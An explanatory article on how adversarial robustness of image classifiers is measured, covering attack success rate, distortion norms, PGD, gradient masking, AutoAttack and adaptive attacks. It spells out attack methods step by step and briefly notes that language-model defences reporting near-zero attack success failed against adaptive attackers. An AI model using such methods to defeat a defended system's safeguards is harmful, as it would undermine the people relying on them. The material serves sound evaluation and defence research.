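# Attack success rate and distortion as measures of robustness

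## What do attack success rate and distortion measure?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving right answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture to one class from a fixed list ("cat", "truck" and so on). Researchers usually report robustness with two numbers, attack success rate (ASR) and distortion. ASR is the share of test cases on which an attack achieves its goal, under stated counting rules. Distortion is the size of a change, and the word is used both for the attacker's change to the input and for the resulting change in the model's output.

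Attack success rate and distortion are both based on the belief that a small change to an input should leave a classifier's answer more or less the same. To understand how the measures depend on this belief, one needs to know what a classifier computes and how researchers measure the size of a change.

### Classifiers, scores and margins

A classifier handles a picture as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one number per pixel, its brightness, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three per pixel, for red, green and blue. The pictures in CIFAR-10, a widely used test set, are 32 pixels wide and 32 high, so each is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Such a list is also a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so two images have a distance between them.

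*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes a neural network as a function that takes an input vector *x* and returns one number for each class. The network's layers first produce raw scores, called logits. A final softmax step turns the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the largest number.

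Suppose a network gives a picture the logits 4.1 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and −2.0 for "truck". The softmax turns these into 57.4, 42.5 and 0.1 per cent, and the label is "cat". The *margin* is the gap between the logits of the chosen class and the runner-up, here 4.1 − 3.8 = 0.3. The label stays "cat" while the margin is above zero and flips to "dog" once the "dog" logit is higher. The scores can therefore change a good deal without affecting the label, and then a tiny further change can flip it. How far the input must move to close the gap depends on how steeply the scores change with the input, which a Lipschitz constant bounds.

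### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model give a wrong output. The idea is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to two 2004 papers on linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, two groups independently found an effective way to search for adversarial examples using a model's gradients.

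One of those groups, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a deep network classified correctly, chose a wrong label for each, and looked for the smallest change that would make the network output that label, while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a deep network, so they approximated it. They used a standard optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label, and searched over the weight to find the smallest change that still worked. The method succeeded for every sample they tried, on all the networks they studied. In one set of pictures, the network AlexNet labels every altered image "ostrich". They had to magnify the differences tenfold to show them in print.

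The same paper's comparison with random noise shows why researchers use attacks. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left handwritten digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51 per cent of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. The direction of a change matters far more than its size, and random testing almost never finds the harmful directions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calculates that if a system fails one time in a billion, a test with a million random trials has just under a 0.1 per cent chance of catching a failure.

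*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, so the weakness is not specific to deep networks. Szegedy's group had already produced adversarial examples for linear models. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) states that human vision remains far more robust than any neural network, despite more than ten years of research on the problem.

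### How big is a small change?

Papers mostly use three measures of size, each computed from the list of changes to the numbers in the image. The L0 norm counts how many numbers changed. The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change. A greyscale image of four pixels, all starting at 0.5, can show how they differ.

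| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel rises by 0.4, three stay put | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All four pixels rise by 0.2 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The two changes are equally large in L2, since √(4 × 0.2²) = 0.4. The single bright pixel is the smaller change in L0 and the larger one in L-infinity.

Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so L-infinity budgets are usually written as fractions of 255. According to Salvatore and colleagues, the most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. It lets an attacker move each of an image's 3,072 numbers up or down by up to eight steps, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing every number by the full amount gives the largest possible L2 distance, √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74.

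An L2 distance of 1.74 is small compared with the distance between two such images drawn at random. Their expected squared distance is 3,072/6 = 512, so they are roughly 22.6 apart, thirteen times as far. This is only a rough yardstick for photographs, because random images look like static. But changing a single colour pixel from black to white also produces an L2 distance of √3, about 1.73. An L2 budget of 1.74 would therefore allow either a faint change across the whole picture or a glaring change to one pixel, while the L-infinity budget of 8/255 rules out the single-pixel change. The choice of norm thus determines which alterations count as small. Carlini and Wagner, who built attacks for all three norms, say that no distance metric perfectly measures what looks similar to people.

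L2 figures from different papers also often need converting before they can be compared, because papers scale them differently. Szegedy's group averaged the squared changes over the pixels before taking the root, so a distortion of 0.058 on a digit of 784 pixels is about 1.6 in plain L2. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), which compared 18 classifiers for the large ImageNet collection, divided L2 distortions by the number of pixels because the models took images of different sizes.

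### The threat model

A threat model specifies what an attacker wants, knows and is allowed to do. The attacker may want any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack, which is harder). Sometimes only one kind of mistake matters. For example, the maker of a malware detector worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless and may not care much about harmless programs flagged as malicious.

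An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model and all its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker may only be able to send queries and see the resulting labels. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, as cryptographers have long done.

An attack must usually keep the altered input within a set distance of the original, measured in a chosen norm. This distance is called the *perturbation budget* and is written epsilon (ε). Some limit is necessary because an attacker could otherwise replace a photograph of a cat with a photograph of a truck, and the label "truck" would be correct.

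The distortion budget also determines what counts as breaking a defence. If the defence's designers claim robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example found under another norm and outside that limit may be useful to know about, but it does not refute the claim. A success rate is of little use without its budget, because the budget can change how defences rank. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, ran 15 attacks against 16 models and found that the order of two defences under the same attack could change with the budget or the number of steps the attack was allowed.

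### Success rate and two kinds of distortion

Once the threat model is set, an evaluator can measure robustness in two ways. The first is to fix the budget and count how often the attack works. If an attack changes the label on 150 out of 200 images that the classifier had labelled correctly, the success rate is 75 per cent. The second is to find the smallest change that makes the attack succeed, which gives a distortion for each image and an average for the set. Su and colleagues report both measures for their 18 models. They read a higher success rate as a sign of a less robust model, and a higher distortion as usually a sign of a more robust one, since the attacker had to work harder.

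*Input distortion* is the size of the change made to the input. In the ostrich pictures, for example, Szegedy and colleagues report an average distortion of about 0.0065 over 64 images, with pixel values running from 0 to 1.

*Output distortion* is the size of the change in a model's output when its input changes slightly. *Adversarial Gain* (Henderson, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a model judging the sentiment of a sentence from a film review, which described the film as lively, fun and dumb. Changing "dumb" to "ineffective" moved the model from 99 per cent confidence in one sentiment to 99 per cent confidence in the other. The input moved by 0.13 on the paper's scale for sentence meaning, while the output moved by 0.64 in Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The two figures can't be compared directly because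 the scales differ, but the output changed almost as much as it could.

Distortion is easy to misread because a high value can indicate either robustness or fragility. A model that fails only under large input distortion is robust, but one that shows large output distortion is fragile.

In the older literature, distortion nearly always means a change to the input. *Designing Adversarially Resilient Classifiers using Resilient Feature Engineering* (2018) describes distortion in the literature of its day as the distance between two inputs. Carlini and Wagner ask how much distortion an attacker must add before the classification changes, and *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses L-infinity and L2 "distortion metrics" to measure how similar two images are. Researchers also studied changes in the output, but under other names. Szegedy's group used "unstability" to describe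 a small change to the input producing a large one at the last layer, and *Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise* (2019), a study of striped noise patterns, measures the average output change as "universal sensitivity".

Success rate and input distortion both depend on the strength of the attack as well as the robustness of the model, as Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Researchers were running a particular attack, recording its success rate and the distortion of the examples it found, and treating the results as metrics of the model's robustness. Su's experiments show how much these results can vary with the attack. A quick one-step attack targeting a randomly chosen wrong label succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time at every setting, while stronger attacks with the same goal reached nearly 100 per cent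 on almost all of the same models.

Distortion has the same problem, because a weak attack may find a large change when a smaller one would have worked. *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Siedel, Gupta and Morozov, 2024) notes that the distortion an attack finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum. *RDI* (2025), which proposes another metric, repeats Weng's complaint for success rates seven years later.

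### The nearness assumption

The usual reason for counting a changed label against the model is the *nearness assumption*, which holds that inputs a small distance apart should receive the same or close outputs. Szegedy and colleagues expected a good network to withstand small perturbations because such a perturbation "cannot change the object category of an image". Carlini and colleagues explicitly assume that small changes under the chosen metric do not alter the true class, and so should not cause the classifier to make an error.

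Attack success rate assumes that an attack does not change an image's correct label. Evaluators normally keep the original label, without asking anyone what the altered image shows, and record a success if the classifier's output differs from it. The formula that Dong and colleagues use also takes its label from the unaltered image. Each success is therefore an error by the model only if the original label is still correct for the altered image. Similarly, a short distance to the nearest adversarial example is considered bad because the correct label is assumed to stay the same over that distance.

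Output distortion can be measured without correct labels. The study of striped noise ignores true labels and measures only how far the model's output departs from its original predictions. A large change in the output counts as a fault only because the input barely changed. Henderson and colleagues make a milder assumption, that the output may change, but only in proportion to the change in the input.

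They also explain why evaluators need the assumption. Ideally, they would compare the model's answer on the altered input with the *oracle label*, the correct one, which in practice means the label that careful human judges would give. That label is often unavailable, so evaluators rely on distance instead. A malicious program that still does its damage after an attacker has rewritten it is still malware, so the right answer is known however much of the file has changed, and Carlini's group see no need to keep the change small. By contrast, someone would have to look at every altered copy of a dog photograph and say whether it still shows a dog, and a small budget lets evaluators skip that step.

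## How is attack success rate computed, and when does a low rate only mean a weak attack?

For a fixed perturbation budget ε, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, give the usual formula for attack success rate:

ASR(ε) = (number of images with f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε) ÷ (number of images tested)

Here x is the original image, x′ is the attack's altered copy, y is the correct label, and f(x′) is the label the classifier gives the copy. The attack succeeds on an image if f(x′) is wrong and the change is within the budget.

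Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still gets right under attack:

robust accuracy(ε) = (number of images the classifier gets right before the attack and under it) ÷ (number of images tested)

Attack success rate and robust accuracy add up to 100 per cent if both are computed over every test image. An image the classifier already got wrong then counts as a successful attack, because a change of zero is within any distortion budget.

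### Which images count?

Many papers leave out the images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, which changes the success rate. RobustBench, for example, is a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers. The top model on its CIFAR-10 list for L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 has 93.68 per cent accuracy on unaltered images (its "clean" accuracy) and 73.71 per cent robust accuracy. Of the 10,000 test images, it gets 9,368 right before the attack and 7,371 right under it. The attack therefore flips 1,997 correct answers, and 632 were already wrong. Over all images, the success rate is (1,997 + 632) ÷ 10,000, or 26.3 per cent. Over the images that the model first got right, it is 1,997 ÷ 9,368, or 21.3 per cent.

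The choice can reverse a ranking. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports a model with 74.97 per cent robust accuracy under the same budget. That is higher than RobustBench's top entry, although the leaderboard did not list the model as of April 2026. The table compares the two models with two older RobustBench entries. One is a small five-layer network from 2020, and the other is a much larger network from 2018 that was adversarially trained, meaning it was trained to classify adversarial examples correctly.

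| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Success rate over all images (%) | Success rate over images first classified correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 95.76 | 74.97 | 25.0 | 21.7 |
| Top RobustBench entry | 93.68 | 73.71 | 26.3 | 21.3 |
| Large network, 2018 | 87.14 | 44.04 | 56.0 | 49.5 |
| Five-layer network, 2020 | 44.73 | 32.64 | 67.4 | 27.0 |

Wu's model gets more images right under attack than the top RobustBench entry, but it looks slightly worse in the last column because it started with more correct answers. The five-layer network looks much better than the large one in that column, mainly because it gets most images wrong before any attack. A program that answers "cat" to every picture would be right on a tenth of CIFAR-10. No attack could change its answer, so the attack success rate over correctly classified images would be zero.

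Excluding images the model already misclassifies isolates the damage done by the attack, and it does not change how several attacks on one model rank. But it is a poor way to compare models, because defended models often make more mistakes on ordinary images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculates that the 98 defended models on RobustBench's list average 87.49 per cent clean accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5 per cent.

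A success rate should therefore be reported with its denominator. Carlini and Wagner used the first 1,000 test images for CIFAR-10 but 1,000 correctly classified images for ImageNet. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports how many images out of 10,000 each of its defended CIFAR-10 models classified correctly: 8,706, 8,174 and 9,006.

The success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. In a targeted attack, an image counts only if the classifier gives the wrong label the attacker chose. *Obfuscated Gradients* uses targeted attacks on ImageNet on the grounds that the dataset has many closely related classes, and mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman may not mean much. A targeted success rate and robust accuracy need not add up to 100 per cent, since a failed attack may still have produced some other wrong label.

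### Projected gradient descent

The formulas take the altered image x′ as given, but finding it is hard. Even if an attacker only moves each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image up or down by the full budget, there are 2^3,072 possible combinations, which is a 925-digit number. Nobody can try them all, so attacks use the model's gradients to search for x′.

The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, describe as the most popular white-box attack of the time. Under an L-infinity budget it works as follows:

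1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the loss, a number that is higher when the network's answer is worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. For the picture that a network called a cat with 57.4 per cent probability, the loss is 0.56.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss, which has one entry for each number in the image. The entry shows how steeply the loss rises or falls as that number goes up.
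4. Move every number by a fixed step, up if its gradient entry is positive and down if it is negative.
5. Pull any number that has left the budget, or the valid range for pixels, back to the nearest allowed value. This is the "projection".
6. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then check the label.

One round computes x_next = P(x_now + α · sign(∇L(x_now))), where L is the loss, ∇L its gradient, α the step size and P the projection.

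*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) uses a budget of 8/255, a step of 2/255 and ten rounds to make adversarial examples for training. With this budget, a colour value of 120 on the 0-to-255 scale can move between 112 and 128. If its gradient entry stays positive, the value rises to 122, 124, 126 and 128 in the first four rounds. The fifth round would take it to 130, so the projection puts it back at 128. If the entry later turns negative, the value comes back down.

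### Why a measured success rate is a lower bound

Anyone can verify a successful attack by running the altered image through the classifier, but a failed attack may mean either that no adversarial example exists within the budget or that the attack missed one. The measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on the true rate, which is the share of images for which some adversarial example exists within the budget. For the same reason, measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

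A measured rate can be far from the true one. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested one defence at a budget of 8/255 and found 51.31 per cent robust accuracy under 50 rounds of PGD, but 42.43 per cent under a stronger set of attacks. Testing with PGD alone would have overstated the robust accuracy by almost nine points.

A proof can sometimes give a lower bound on robust accuracy. For the five-layer network in the table, RobustBench lists 32.24 per cent *provable* robust accuracy, which means that a proof rules out any adversarial example within the budget for that share of the images. Under the best attack, the network's accuracy is 32.64 per cent. The true figure lies between the two, so no future attack can lower the result by more than 0.4 points. Most entries on the list have no such proof, and their scores could fall much further.

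Without a proof of robustness, an evaluator can run several attacks and count an image as broken if any of them works. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) did this for a face-recognition network with a defence meant to protect the privacy of its training data. A random-search attack left 88.8 per cent accuracy, which on its own would suggest a very robust model. Two versions of PGD left 0.9 per cent each, and a fourth attack left 16.9 per cent. No image withstood all four attacks, so the combined robust accuracy was zero.

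### Gradient masking and defensive distillation

PGD relies on a gradient that points towards a wrong answer. Some defences distort the gradient without removing the adversarial examples, which researchers call *gradient masking*. The attack's success rate then falls, even though the model is no more robust than before.

Defensive distillation is a well-documented example. Its designers trained one network normally and used its probabilities as training labels for a second network of the same size. A picture of a seven might carry the label "80 per cent seven, 20 per cent one" instead of "seven". During training, both networks divided their logits by a constant called the temperature before the softmax step. After training, the second network ran at temperature 1. The success rate of attacks fell from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Training at a higher temperature seemed to make attacks much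 less successful. On handwritten digits, the reported success rate was 91 per cent at temperature 1, 24 per cent at 5 and 0.5 per cent at 100.

Carlini and Wagner found that the defence mainly made the logits bigger. A network that divides its logits by 100 during training learns to produce logits about 100 times larger, and they stay that large when the division stops. The absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

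The cat picture shows why this stops an attack. Multiplying its logits by 100 changes them from 4.1 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and −2.0 for "truck" to 410, 380 and −200. The label is still "cat", and the same changes to the picture would still turn it into "dog". But the probability of "dog" drops from 42.5 per cent to about one in ten trillion, the loss drops from 0.56 to almost zero, and the gradient of the loss nearly disappears. If the original margin had been 1.1 instead of 0.3, the probability of "dog" would have been too small for a 32-bit number to hold, and the gradient would have been rounded to exactly zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow.

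Carlini and Wagner's attacks used the differences between logits instead of the softmax probabilities, so the gradient did not vanish. They succeeded on 100 per cent of images under all three norms. This rate is not directly comparable with the earlier 0.5 per cent, because it includes successes that required changes of any size. But the changes were hardly larger than those needed for undefended networks. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the temperature experiment, an older attack again failed more often as the temperature rose, while the average distance their own attack needed had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

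Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, strengthened them until that network was very confident in the wrong label, and tested them on the distilled network. When the confidence was high enough, all of them fooled the distilled network too. Dividing the logits by the temperature made an older attack work again, but not the one-step gradient attack, and they could not explain why.

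Two years later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* showed that the problem was common. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They matched their attacks to the cause of the masking:

- Some defences pass the image through a step that has no usable gradient, such as a filter that removes noise. The attacker runs the filter as normal but replaces it with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. If the filter barely changes the image, the attacker can simply pretend it is not there.
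- Some defences alter the image at random before classifying it. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Some defences run a long loop of computations in which the gradient shrinks to nothing or blows up. The attacker rewrites the problem so that the gradient does not have to pass through the loop.

These attacks left six of the seven defences with at most 9 per cent accuracy and the seventh with 55 per cent. The other two defences used adversarial training, and the attacks did not refute their claims.

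An evaluator can check for signs of gradient masking. A multi-step attack should do better than a single-step one, and an attacker who can see the model's parameters should do better than one who cannot. Random search should not find adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. A larger distortion budget should raise the success rate, and an unlimited budget should bring it to 100 per cent, since the attacker can then replace the picture. If any of these checks fails, the attack is probably flawed. Athalye and colleagues caution that the checks may not catch every case of masking.

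### AutoAttack

The evaluator must also choose PGD's settings, such as the step size and the loss, and a poor choice makes a model look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove those choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

The first is Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that uses the cross-entropy loss and sets its own step size. The step size starts at twice the budget. At set checkpoints, if the loss has not been rising often enough, Auto-PGD halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

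The second is Auto-PGD with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. In its basic form, this loss is minus the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For the cat picture it is −0.3 ÷ 6.1, or about −0.049. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives the same result, −30 ÷ 610, so the logit scaling behind defensive distillation has no effect. AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the loss and tries nine wrong classes in turn, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10.

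The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces each of nine wrong labels. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not directly affect it. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the model. However, the face-recognition example shows that random search can be weak by itself.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and more than ten points lower for 13 models. Even papers that tried to follow published guidelines could fail to test their defences properly. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and do not claim it is the strongest possible attack.

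Using a well-known attack does not guarantee a good test either, because the code may be faulty. Cinà and colleagues describe three recurring problems with published tests:

- Papers use different models and measures. One gives the success rate at a fixed budget and another the median size of the change, so readers can't compare them.
- Public software libraries rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code. Some versions contain bugs or crash.
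- Some attacks get more computing effort than others, for instance through extra restarts.

The study compared 102 attacks on nine networks, giving each the same number of passes through the model. It plotted how robust accuracy fell as the perturbation budget grew, and scored each attack by how close its curve came to the lowest accuracy that any of the attacks reached. Auto-PGD scored 90.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 with one library's code and 26 per cent with another's. Such gaps often came from small differences, such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Two papers may therefore both report "robustness to Auto-PGD" after tests of very different strength. A perfect score shows only that an attack matched the best of the 102, and a stronger attack may still exist.

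### Attacks adapted to the defence

People can also design defences around a fixed set of attacks, deliberately or by accident. A real attacker who knows how a defence works would change the attack to suit, so an evaluator should test each defence with an *adaptive attack* built to defeat it. *Obfuscated Gradients* points out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that no method does.

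RobustBench's maintainers treat adaptive attacks as a complement to AutoAttack and invite outsiders to submit them. The leaderboard gives each model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its "best known" robust accuracy, which is the lowest that anyone has shown. For most entries the two are equal or nearly so. The exceptions include several defences that add a component to an existing robust network:

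| Added component | Network without it (%) | With it, under AutoAttack (%) | With it, best known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| Stable Neural ODE | 66.56 | 71.28 | 64.20 |

All three additions appeared to improve robustness under AutoAttack, but after correction each scored below the network it was added to. MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, was corrected using Auto-PGD with a smooth approximation in place of the added component. The Neural ODE model was corrected using adversarial examples made on the original network. The attackers made a special effort against the additions, so the comparison with the original networks may be a little unfair, but it leaves no evidence that any of the additions helped. The MeanSparse correction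 also changed the top of the leaderboard, where the uncorrected figure of 75.28 per cent would have put it first. In July 2026 Bunzel still used the uncorrected figure to call MeanSparse the most robust model on the list.

Further attacks sometimes remove most of a defence's reported robust accuracy. k-Winners-Take-All, which keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of a network, had 18.50 per cent robust accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench now lists it at 7.40 per cent, after a test using Square Attack with 30 restarts and Auto-PGD with one. A separate adaptive attack reduced another network with the same defence to 0.16 per cent. Four other defences rank lower on RobustBench, with robust accuracies of 1.35, 0.28, 0.26 and 0.00 per cent. They classify between 89 and 94 per cent of unaltered images correctly, but under attack they do little or no better than an undefended network,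 which scores zero.

The leaderboard excludes defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop while classifying. According to Huang and colleagues, this is because adaptive attacks often break such defences, and testing them properly takes more care and computing time.

This history is a reason to be cautious about new records. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, adds a component to the top-ranked RobustBench network and reports that robust accuracy rises from 74.1 to 76.4 per cent. Wang acknowledges that the component obscures gradients, and built a test for it that attacks two smoother stand-ins for the model and then runs Square Attack. This is a serious attempt at an adaptive evaluation, but the original network scores 74.1 per cent on it, slightly more than the 73.71 per cent on RobustBench, so the test is no harsher than AutoAttack on that network. The reported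 gain of 2.3 points is also close to the 2.2 points that MeanSparse lost under a better attack.

The same has happened with defences for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that defences with reported attack success rates near zero failed against attackers who adapted to them.

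## What does the distance to the nearest adversarial example add?

At a budget of 8/255, an attack that needs a change of 1/255 and one that needs 7/255 both count as successes. The *minimum adversarial distortion* tells them apart. It is the smallest input distortion that changes the model's decision on a given input. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, define it as:

Δ(x) = the smallest ‖r‖ for which f(x + r) ≠ f(x)

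Here x is the image, r is the change, and f gives the model's label. Δ(x) is the distance from the image to the model's decision boundary, the surface where the label changes. Carlini and colleagues use the correct label y in place of f(x), so an image the model already misclassifies has a distance of zero.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

The distance an attack finds is an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, because the attack may have missed a closer one. The error can be large. On a CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner's own version of the DeepFool attack found a mean L2 distance of 0.85, while their new attack found 0.17.

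Loose estimates of this distance can also rank models in the wrong order. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested two ImageNet networks and measured the L2 size of each adversarial change as a percentage of the image's L2 norm. A one-step gradient attack gave averages of 3.5 per cent for CaffeNet and 4.7 per cent for GoogLeNet, so GoogLeNet looked more robust. DeepFool found much smaller changes, averaging 0.27 per cent for CaffeNet and 0.19 per cent for GoogLeNet, so CaffeNet looked more robust.

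The distance also has upper limits. An attacker can turn any image plain grey without changing any pixel value by more than 0.5, so at an L-infinity budget of 0.5 no classifier can do better than guessing. For handwritten digits, the median L2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, as Carlini and colleagues note, so a larger reported median must be a mistake.

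### Minimum-norm attacks

PGD is a *fixed-budget* attack. It maximizes the loss within the budget, and often uses the whole budget even when a smaller change would be enough to cause an error. A *minimum-norm* attack instead looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label.

DeepFool does this by treating the network as if it were linear around the current image:

1. For each other class, compute the gap between its logit and the logit of the original class, and how steeply that gap changes with the pixels (the L2 norm of its gradient).
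2. Divide the gap by the steepness, which gives an estimated distance to the boundary with that class.
3. Move the image straight to the nearest estimated boundary.
4. If the label has not changed, repeat from the new point.

In practice the attack also makes the final change 2 per cent larger, to push the image over the boundary.

The class with the smallest margin is not always the closest. In the earlier cat picture, the "dog" logit is 0.3 below "cat" and the "truck" logit is 6.1 below. If the steepness is 0.5 for "dog" and 12.2 for "truck", the estimated distances are 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6 and 6.1 ÷ 12.2 = 0.5, so DeepFool moves the picture toward "truck" even though "dog" is the runner-up.

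For a linear classifier, this calculation gives the exact minimum in one step. Deep networks have curved boundaries, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFool may not find the smallest change.

Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack minimises a weighted sum, as Szegedy's group did, but with a gap between logits in place of the network's loss. It picks a wrong label and searches for the change δ that minimises

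‖δ‖² + c · g(x + δ)

where g is the amount by which the target's logit trails the highest other logit, or zero once the target leads. If the weight c is too small, the image barely moves and keeps its label. If c is too large, the search rushes towards the wrong label and makes a bigger change than it needs. On handwritten digits, the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always worked, but the changes grew. The attack therefore runs many times with different values of c, looking for the smallest one that succeeds. To find the nearest wrong label of any kind, an evaluator repeats the whole process for every wrong class and keeps the closest result.

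The Carlini–Wagner attack is slow. In a test by Siedel and colleagues, it took about 40 times as long as a simpler method, which runs PGD in tiny steps and stops as soon as the label changes. The simpler method still found closer examples for some images. Siedel and colleagues recommend running two attacks and keeping the smaller distance for each image, which can lower the upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example but never raise it.

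### Empirical robustness and the missing failures

Some attacks fail on some images, and an average has to deal with those images somehow. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, the guide to a popular Python library, define a metric called *empirical robustness*:

ER = (1 ÷ |I|) × Σ ‖x′ − x‖ ÷ ‖x‖, summed over the images in I

I is the set of images on which the attack changed the label, |I| is the number of them, and x′ is the altered copy of x. The formula leaves out every image on which the attack failed. These are often the images on which the model is most robust, so a model that resists most attacks can score worse than one that resists none:

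| Model | Successful attacks | Relative change in each success | Empirical robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resists most attacks | 1 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Resists none | 10 of 10 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The second model gets twice the score, although the attack broke it every time.

Other papers also average over successes only. In *EAD*, for example, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017) attacked one ImageNet network with several methods. The Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded every time, with a mean L2 distortion of 0.705. A one-step attack succeeded 1 per cent of the time, with a mean of 0.187. Judged by the means alone, the network looks almost four times as fragile under the attack that nearly always failed. An average over successes can be lower than the true mean over all images, because the missing images may have much larger distances.

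Siedel and colleagues also found that the toolbox's versions of PGD do not stop when the label changes, so they measure the budget instead of the distance. The empirical robustness function is supposed to stop attacks early, but in their tests this worked for only one attack, and the distances it found were not especially small.

A mean distance should at least be reported with a success rate. Siedel's group included failed attacks in the average. On an adversarially trained network, both of their attacks failed on 4 per cent of images, and they assigned those images the largest distance found for any other image. This is better than leaving the images out, but the assigned distance is a guess.

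### Means, medians and curves

Even with perfect attacks, the mean distance can hide risk. Suppose every image has a distance of 1.0 on model A. On model B, half the images have a distance of 0.1 and half have a distance of 3.0. B has the higher mean, (0.1 + 3.0) ÷ 2 = 1.55, but an attacker with a budget of 0.5 succeeds on half the images on B and on none on A. The large distances for half of B's images raise the mean but don't protect the other half.

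A curve of robust accuracy against budget shows the difference. If both models classify every unaltered image correctly, some points on their curves are:

| Budget | Robust accuracy of A (%) | Robust accuracy of B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 50 |
| 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

The success rate at a given budget is 100 per cent minus the height of the curve at that point. The mean distance is the whole area under the curve:

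mean distance = ∫ robust accuracy(ε) dε, from ε = 0 upwards

For A, the area is 1.0 × 100% = 1.0. For B, it is 0.1 × 100% + 2.9 × 50% = 1.55.

The median distance is the budget at which the attack succeeds on half the images. If the attack fails on fewer than half, an evaluator can still compute the median by counting each failure as "farther than any distance found", because the exact distances for those images don't affect it. But the median gives little information about the most fragile images. If 49 per cent of a model's images had a distance of 0.01 and the rest had a distance of 1.0, the median would be 1.0. For B, the median falls in the gap between 0.1 and 3.0, and moving one image from one half to the other would shift it to 0.1 or 3.0, depending on the direction of the move.

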